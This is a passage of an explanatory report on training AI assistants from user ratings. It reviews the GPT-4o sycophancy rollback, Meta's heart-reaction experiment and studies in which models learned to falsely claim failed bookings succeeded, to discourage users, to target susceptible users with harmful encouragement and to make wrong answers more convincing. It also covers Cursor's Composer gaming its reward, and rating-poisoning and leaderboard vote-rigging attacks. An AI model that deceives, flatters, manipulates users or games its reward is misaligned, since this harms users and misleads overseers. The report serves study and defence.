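The type of agreement also matters. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In these data, at least, users may mainly be rewarding warmth, which is harmless if the advice is sound.

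### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company's main account of what went wrong is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update that made its model more sycophantic combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours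 agreeable answers, which had "likely" amplified the shift.

Before launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some experts at the company who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite these impressions, citing the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

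The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

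The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation that gives more detail about the A/B test. According to the summary, the released version, known internally as HH, won because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than its testers' doubts.

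The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on user ratings, as the training did. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings will learn to flatter, and a test that counts those ratings will then show an improvement. A self-improving system that uses ratings both to write edits and to accept them has the same weakness, and it may have no expert testers to object.

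It is harder to say how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without it and the other changes could have played a part. Memory is a plausible contributor. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The GPT-4o update is good evidence that a bad model can have strong user metrics, but weaker evidence of the cause of its problems.

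### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives a clearer view of cause and effect, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the user signal. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. The reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. (Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.)

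Before using hearts as a training target, the team checked whether its reward model could predict them. The reward model scored answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tried those versions on them. This suggests that a company can estimate how users will react to a new model before they use it. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the scores may be misleading once a chatbot is trained to raise them.

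The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three new versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

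The increases in hearts are small in absolute terms because hearts are rare. Out of a million messages, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's percentage increase runs from just under 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

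Meanwhile, the helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These scores come from another reward model, so they measure quality imperfectly, but that model was trained on expert annotations rather than heart reactions.

Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot learned to produce farewells. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

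Most of the other changes were in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

### The case for using hearts anyway

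Han and colleagues still think the signal is worth having because hearts come from users themselves. Conventional training relies on annotators who follow researchers' guidelines, which may not reflect what ordinary users want. The team argues that the moderate version struck a healthy balance, with more hearts, a small loss of helpfulness and none of the repetitive goodbyes. They recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because predicted hearts alone would "over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

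This is a reasonable position for a product that is meant to be pleasant, since people who use a chatbot for company may well be better served by a warmer one. But a small weight reduced the side effects without removing them. The moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and its rate of safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's. The researchers chose the balance by training several versions and examining the results by hand. A system that edits itself every few hours would need an automatic way to choose it, including measures of what hearts don't capture.

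### Are users who come back better off?

Han and colleagues also defend hearts on the ground that people who give them tend to keep using the product. New users whose ratio of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. For thumbs-up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds, while a higher ratio of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

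That doesn't establish that earning more hearts makes people stay. The comparison is between different people, and an enthusiastic person may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, whatever the chatbot does. The analysis adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day, but it couldn't adjust for temperament. The A/B test could have provided better evidence, since it assigned users at random, but Han and colleagues report its results only for hearts, not for retention.

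Even if hearts do cause people to return, it wouldn't follow that they are better off, since people return to slot machines as well as to good doctors. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot that took people's side made them more willing to come back and less willing to mend their relationships. If The Decoder's account is right, the sycophantic GPT-4o also won its A/B test because people returned to it often. For some products, a return visit is even a bad sign. A customer who contacts support again the next day may be doing so because the first answer didn't work.

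After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction. Counting return visits would bring back much of the same bias. Asking people a month later whether the advice worked out would be more informative, since they would then know whether the apology was accepted or the new job was a mistake. Claude users who regretted what they had done gave low ratings, which suggests that people mark down bad advice once they see the consequences. But a delay won't help with harm that users never discover. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

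## Can a system win good ratings by deceiving its users?

Users can mark down a failure only if they know about it. Suppose the booking system goes down while an assistant is reserving a restaurant table. If the assistant admits this, the customer is annoyed and may click thumbs-down. If it says the table is booked, the customer clicks thumbs-up and finds out at the restaurant. Few people will then go back to the chat to change their rating.

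Training on ratings can produce an assistant that lies like this even if nobody wants one. A language model's answers vary at random, so a mostly honest assistant will occasionally claim a success it didn't have. Suppose it does so after 1% of failed bookings, and customers give a thumbs-up to 60% of the false claims but only 5% of the honest apologies. If each new version copies the mix of answers that earned a thumbs-up, the odds of a false claim rise twelvefold with each round of training, and the share of failed bookings that the assistant reports as successes goes from 1% to 11%, then 59%, then 95%.

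### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, and had other language models play the users and rate each of its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both groups with KTO. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

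The conversations came from four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk enjoyed it and rated later answers higher | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards the risk |
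| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it sometimes gave poor advice on risky choices and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour spread within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In follow-up runs of the therapy setting, the model reached a rate of 100% harmful answers to susceptible users on the most dangerous topics.

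In one booking conversation, a user wanted a table for two for an anniversary. The booking tool returned an error and an instruction not to provide false information. The trained model told the user it had booked the table for Friday 13 September at 7:30 pm. In other conversations, it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggested the user might not want to go after all.

### Singling out a few users

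At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. Real people vary more, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixed population. In the most uneven mix, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model could read notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

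The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, the researchers gave it two nearly identical descriptions of a man called Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When he was described as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. When he was described as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

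This is hard to notice from the outside. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will see two susceptible users on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The small percentage also offers little protection in a large product, because 2% of a million rated conversations still gives the model 20,000 examples from which to learn the pattern.

Labelling people as gullible might make the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with susceptible users making up half the population. In one version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target susceptible users even faster than when they were labelled gullible, perhaps because its safety training had made it careful with people described that way.

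In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others. When a model can't reliably identify susceptible users, it also gives harmful answers to some people who would not reward such answers.

### Two safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used HH-RLHF and a second set of human judgements about safe answers, and in some runs this data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

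They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, guided by a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected answers as thumbs-down examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions didn't always add their benefits together.

In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began discouraging people from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. The booking tool failed, and instead of saying so, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge could see the error message, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still let many answers like this through. Discouraging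 users is arguably worse than lying to them, because they won't go to the cinema and find out that the booking failed.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the rest. Among the answers that passed, the slightly more indulgent ones probably got better ratings, and training may have made the model more indulgent than any answer in the data. If so, developers can't make a model safe just by removing the bad examples, because the more indulgent of the remaining answers still get better ratings.

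In a talk about the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compares the process to whack-a-mole. Developers detect and remove one manipulative behaviour, but the incentive remains, so another appears that their detector doesn't catch.

### Why standard tests missed the change

A company might try to catch such a model before release with standard safety tests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report scores on three such tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxicity, in the conference version of their paper. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's opinion of a poem or argument depends on whether the user likes it or wrote it. The toxicity test measures how often at least one of a model's 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher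 scores are worse on all three.

| Version of the model | Sycophancy: answers | Sycophancy: opinions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
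| Advice on a risky choice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that had learned to lie about bookings scored exactly the same as before training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. Adding safety data more than halved two of the scores, so a company relying on these tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked, even though it had barely reduced harm in the therapy conversations.

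The tests didn't detect the change because they don't recreate the situations in which the model misbehaves. A quiz question doesn't involve a failed booking or a user described in notes as gullible. To find the problem, testers would need conversations like those in training, which outsiders usually can't get.

Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect manipulation either, because the reasoning only occasionally contained an admission of it. When the researchers had a trained model think in a private scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that methamphetamine was the only way for an exhausted man to keep his job.

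### Would real people be fooled?

The results may not apply to real users, because language models played all the users and the researchers had instructed them on what to reward. Some of the settings were also artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a risk reliably enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulations can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in real products. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers, because a small minority was enough to produce the behaviour in their experiment. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly exposing them to a model that might encourage addiction or violence.

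Llama-3-8B is also a small model. The researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. Even the largest of these is small compared with the models used in major products today. A more capable model might have stronger safety training, but it might also be better at finding subtle ways to please users.

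The booking result is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on unusual users. Anyone who can't see the error will be pleased to hear that the booking went through. The therapy result depends on the assumption that some people give high ratings to dangerous encouragement. This is plausible, because Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their view of reality, but nobody knows how many people would rate such encouragement highly in conversations about drugs or theft.

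Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and in the other it wrote a program. They then paid 35 people experienced in careful reading and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the answers were correct. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the programmers had ten, and neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

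In all three versions of the experiment, people approved the trained model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The table also shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
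| Questions, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row comes closest to learning from user ratings, since the reward model learned from ordinary users' votes. In the last row, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

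The trained models had become better at appearing correct. On the reading task, they made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

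Lazy evaluators don't explain the result. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the version, made more mistakes with the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than training in general.

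However, these evaluators were paid and had limited time, and real users may be harder to deceive in some ways and easier in others. Someone who uses a program for a week may find a bug that a ten-minute check would miss. But users often know less about the subject than these evaluators did, and many rate an answer within seconds. An assistant also has more information about its users than a model has about an anonymous evaluator, and Williams and colleagues expect this to make users easier to exploit.

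### Later experiments with simulated users

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training makes a model less honest outside the conversations it learned from. They used Llama-3.1-8B as a therapist and GPT-4o-mini as its patients, some of whom were "biased" users with unhealthy wishes. They trained the therapist on the 10,000 conversations with the highest satisfaction scores. The KTO version also used the 10,000 lowest-scoring conversations as bad examples.

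The effect on a general test of deception was small. With KTO, the deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 31.1% when 10% were and 32.2% when all of them were. The test has only about 180 questions, so the first increase amounts to about six answers. The change was larger on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, where the honesty score for providing facts fell from 48.0 to 41.4 when 5% of users were biased. The study provides some evidence that dishonesty spreads beyond the training setting, but this is much weaker than the original experiment's evidence of deception within that setting.

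The experiments described so far changed the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, instead changed its instructions, as Costa's system does. A proposer model read a batch of conversations and their scores, then rewrote the instructions. If the new instructions raised the average score on the same batch, they joined a pool of candidates for further testing and editing. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, followed the instructions, while the proposers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, among the most capable models of their time.

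One of their three tasks adapted the therapy experiment. Simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights were spying on them. Notes on past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. Trusting users rewarded agreement, while sceptical users rewarded sensible answers. Both kinds of training could produce a model that agreed with trusting users and corrected sceptical ones.

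The misbehaviour was easier to discover when it came from edited instructions than from retrained weights. When edited instructions caused frequent misbehaviour, the strategy was usually written there in plain language. It appeared less consistently in the reasoning of models with retrained weights. The researchers then had a language model delete the offending lines from the instructions, which reduced the misbehaviour and raised the score for what they actually wanted.

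This is a good reason to prefer readable edits when learning from ratings, but the offending lines may be harder to find in practice than they were in the experiment. The researchers told the model doing the deleting exactly which behaviour to look for. In most runs they had also asked the proposer to suggest ways of exploiting the score, because the proposers seemed reluctant to do so unprompted, which is mildly reassuring about current models. Instructions can also leave out a fault that the model already has, since it will misbehave without being told to, and a few sets of instructions caused misbehaviour indirectly without describing it.

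### What has happened in live products

A model trained on live user behaviour has a huge number of chances to produce, by accident, something that gets rewarded. Cursor also trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on which suggestions people accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a behaviour that appears once in a million requests would appear at least 400 times a day.

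Besides issuing the broken commands that kept its failures out of the training data, Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits to the user's code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Any single question could look sensible, because a good programmer also asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The engineers noticed the problem because they were tracking how often Composer edited code at all. They changed the reward, and Jackson and colleagues say that editing would otherwise have fallen sharply.

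Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with when training uses real users instead of simulated tasks. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will complain, and engineers can treat each complaint as a bug report. They also report that, in an A/B test of the approach, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

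The argument is sound for failures that users notice. Programmers tend to notice many of them because they run the code, and whether they keep an edit is better evidence than whether they thank the model for it. The argument doesn't work for the booking assistant's lie, because users don't complain about it until long after they have given their rating. Cursor expects its models to work for hours without supervision, with users judging the finished result. Users will see less of what the model did, so the quality of the signal will depend on how well they can check that result.

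Both of Composer's known tricks exploited the way Cursor calculated the reward and didn't require users to believe anything false. Other products have learned to please people in obvious ways, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the farewells that earned hearts at Meta. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI don't describe a model that learned from live feedback to lie about failed work or to single out susceptible users. The evidence for those behaviours comes from simulations, while the evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people comes from a controlled experiment.

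Companion chatbots may be an exception. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They think this training could have contributed to at least one of them. But companion apps also attract lonely people and encourage role-play, and nobody has published a comparison with the same chatbot trained without user feedback.

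## Can users or outsiders steer a system through their ratings?

Raters can also mislead a system on purpose. A hotel owner could give a travel assistant a thumbs-up whenever it recommends their hotel and a thumbs-down whenever it recommends the one across the road. If the assistant learns from these ratings, it may start recommending the owner's hotel to other people.

A lone user like this controls only the questions they ask and the ratings they give. They can't write the answers or see how the company trains the model. A coordinated group has the same powers but more accounts, and it can agree on a target. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets, though they used messages rather than ratings. A competitor can pay for accounts, and may want the product to get worse.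 Staff whose pay depends on satisfaction scores may find it easiest to influence the ratings. A support manager can raise the score without any false ratings by sending the survey only to customers whose problem went away.

### Why honest ratings don't drown out planted ones

When few users leave ratings, one person can substantially change an assistant's approval rate on a narrow topic. If users rate 0.1% of answers, about the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts, an assistant that gives 100,000 answers about a particular medicine will get about 100 honest ratings for them. One person who rates three or four answers a day can match that in a month. If 70 of the honest ratings are thumbs-up and all 100 planted ones are thumbs-down, approval falls from 70% to 35%. If users had rated every answer, the same 100 planted ratings would have lowered approval by less than a tenth of a percentage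 point.

If a system gives n answers on a topic, users rate a fraction r of them, and someone plants m more ratings, the planted share of that topic's ratings is m ÷ (rn + m). A company that watches only its overall score may miss planted ratings on one topic, because 100 extra thumbs-down among 100,000 ratings barely change that score.

An attacker could also target the gate. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each average 4.0 stars over 400 honest ratings. If someone adds 65 five-star ratings for the candidate, its average rises by 0.14 to 4.14. That gain is nearly three times what Costa's gate requires, and it is statistically significant if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star.

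### Teaching a model a false claim

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could change what a model asserts. The simulated attacker can send messages and vote on the replies, but the model writes every reply. The company running the model then retrains it on everyone's votes.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and the researchers checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained the model with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. One false claim was about an invented animal called a "wag". Before training, the model chose this claim over the correct answer in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker with direct access to the training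 data raised this to 97%.

Each question had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. The weaker attack therefore removed the model's preference for the truth, and only the stronger one made it favor the false claim.

Made-up financial news was easier to plant. The model chose it 80.7% of the time after the attack, up from 34%. The number of planted examples mattered more than their share. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary feedback did little to cancel the attack because it was mostly unrelated to the false claim. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

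The attack worked less well when the model had to answer in its own words. It kept giving its original answers about the animal and the news even after training on up to 5,000 examples, 40% of them planted. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Far fewer planted examples were enough to produce insecure code. With the standard 200, the model switched off a security check in 60% of its programs, perhaps because it could already write code that way. The effect was much smaller with DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of answers, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

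These results show that votes can change which facts a small model favours, but they are weak evidence that one person could do the same to a major product. The researchers assembled the feedback themselves, both models have only about 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. One user is unlikely to supply a tenth of a large company's training data, although the result with 100 examples in 10,000 suggests that a much smaller share can matter.

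Edits to readable instructions are vulnerable too. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that turn session records into shared instructions. When an attacker supplied 3 of the 30 records, the harmful behaviour entered the instructions in 91% of trials on one system, with its optional quality checks switched off, and in 61.5% on another.

### Rigged votes in public rankings

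Researchers have studied planted votes in most detail on Chatbot Arena, a site that publicly ranks models using people's votes between anonymous pairs. This isn't training, because a vote changes a model's rank and not its behaviour. But a ranking, like a gate, uses people's opinions to decide which version is better.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple classifier could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, which defeats the anonymity of the voting. In an attack they simulated using real voting records, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, while moving the lowest-ranked model they considered up four places took only 381. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes, so each planted vote counts for more. But the site picks models at random, so casting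 those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 exchanges with it.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can change a target model's ranking even by voting on comparisons between other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, models rose by about 10 places when the attacker used every comparison and by 4 when the attacker used only those involving the target.

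Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, in a dataset of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 planted votes were enough to raise an entry two or three places. Larger datasets required more planted votes, but only in rough proportion to their size.

They also found that an attacker can manipulate the ranking with sincere votes, by asking questions that suit the favoured model and then voting for whichever answer is better. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian. Screening for dishonest raters would not catch this, because each vote is a fair judgment of the two answers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. For product ratings, this could backfire by giving more influence to topics with few ratings, which are the easiest to flood.

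All of these attacks took place in simulations. When Huang and colleagues published their paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

### Making planted ratings expensive

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can give. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

cost = (N ÷ m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + set-up cost,

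where N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number allowed per account, and N ÷ m is rounded up. If each account can rate a topic only once, the 100 planted ratings about a medicine require 100 accounts. If each can rate it ten times, they require ten.

The researchers estimated that their attack would cost about $440 against a system with no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Rejecting repeated questions would add about $2.20 per action, or more than $450,000 for the 206,000 exchanges, because the attacker would need a new classifier for each question. This defence would protect an ordinary product much less, because the attacker already knows which assistant they are rating.

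Account limits also affect honest people. A cap set at the median level of use would restrict half of them, and compulsory logins may change who takes part and what they ask. These limits don't stop a wealthy attacker from hiring real people to vote, or a manager from choosing which customers receive the survey.

### Finding hostile raters

Another approach is to look for people whose ratings seem wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, did this at Meta with users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. They trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels in the rest. They removed users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, along with suspicious labels from everyone else, and trained a final model on what remained. The table shows how often the final model made mistakes.

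| Users | Errors with all labels | Errors after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% |
| Half give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% |
| Half submit only subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 28% |

Removal did little harm when everyone was honest and helped a lot against general troublemakers. It made things worse against trolls who concentrated on one kind of message and always told the same lie. Their behaviour is closer to that of someone planting a false claim. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on a public chatbot designed to learn from its users, also favours judging people by their behaviour across many messages. Troublemakers were common enough to matter. Crowdworkers who reviewed messages from the public to that chatbot for Ju and colleagues judged 31% to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

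An attacker can also evade detection by mixing in normal votes. Min and colleagues tested a detector for unusual voting patterns. When about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

A system can keep all its raters, estimate how reliable each one is, and weight their ratings accordingly. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, simulated 50 users, with five of them labelling each message. The method inferred the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls who lied 95% of the time. This works because the system can reverse the answers of someone who is almost always wrong. But when the trolls answered mostly at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a simple majority vote.

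The method sorts raters into two camps but doesn't identify which one is honest. Ilagan assumed that most messages were safe and trusted the camp whose ratings matched that assumption. The method also needs several people to judge the same message, but most product users get answers that nobody else sees. Asking other customers to rate those answers would mean showing them private conversations.

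Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has plenty of overlapping ratings but still has trouble with hostile raters. Volunteers rate notes attached to misleading posts, and the system looks for notes that people with different biases approve of. It also filters out raters who often disagree with its decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the system's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published no helpful notes. By then, the bad raters had shifted the consensus that the filter used to identify them. Even with only honest raters, the system failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in simulations with realistic rating patterns.

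### Medians and incentives to be honest

A team can also replace the average with the median, the middle rating when all are sorted. Suppose an answer has 100 honest ratings (40 five-star, 40 four-star and 20 three-star), and an attacker adds one-star ratings.

| Planted one-star ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.46 | 4 |
| 70 | 2.88 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 2 |

The median resists a moderate attack but becomes unreliable as planted ratings approach half the total. It also hides small improvements. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the median is the majority verdict, so it stays the same when approval rises from 70% to 80%.

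Medians also reduce the reward for exaggerating. Suppose three people share an office and want the thermostat at 18, 20 and 24 degrees. If they use the average, the person who wants 24 can get it by asking for 34. If they use the median, the thermostat stays at 20 whether that person asks for 24 or 34.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that under one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But with k raters, any fully strategyproof method will in some cases deliver at most 1/k of the average benefit of the best possible system, which is 1% for 100 raters. The proof of this limit uses a result from voting theory, which implies that such a method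 must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median and makes a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. The comparisons must also cover a wide range of possible answers. This might suit a panel of paid raters, but most product users rate one answer or none. It also wouldn't stop a competitor who wants the assistant to be bad, since that person has no need to lie.

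### How a defence can silence honest users

Suppose 1,000 people rate an assistant, and 50 of them are blind and use screen readers. An edit puts the answers into tables that the screen readers garble. The 50 give it one star, while everyone else likes the tables and gives five. The average drops from 5.0 to 4.8, which at least hints at a problem, but the median stays at five. A system that weights people by their agreement with the majority will count the 50 less, and a fraud detector may remove them because 50 accounts gave the same low rating.

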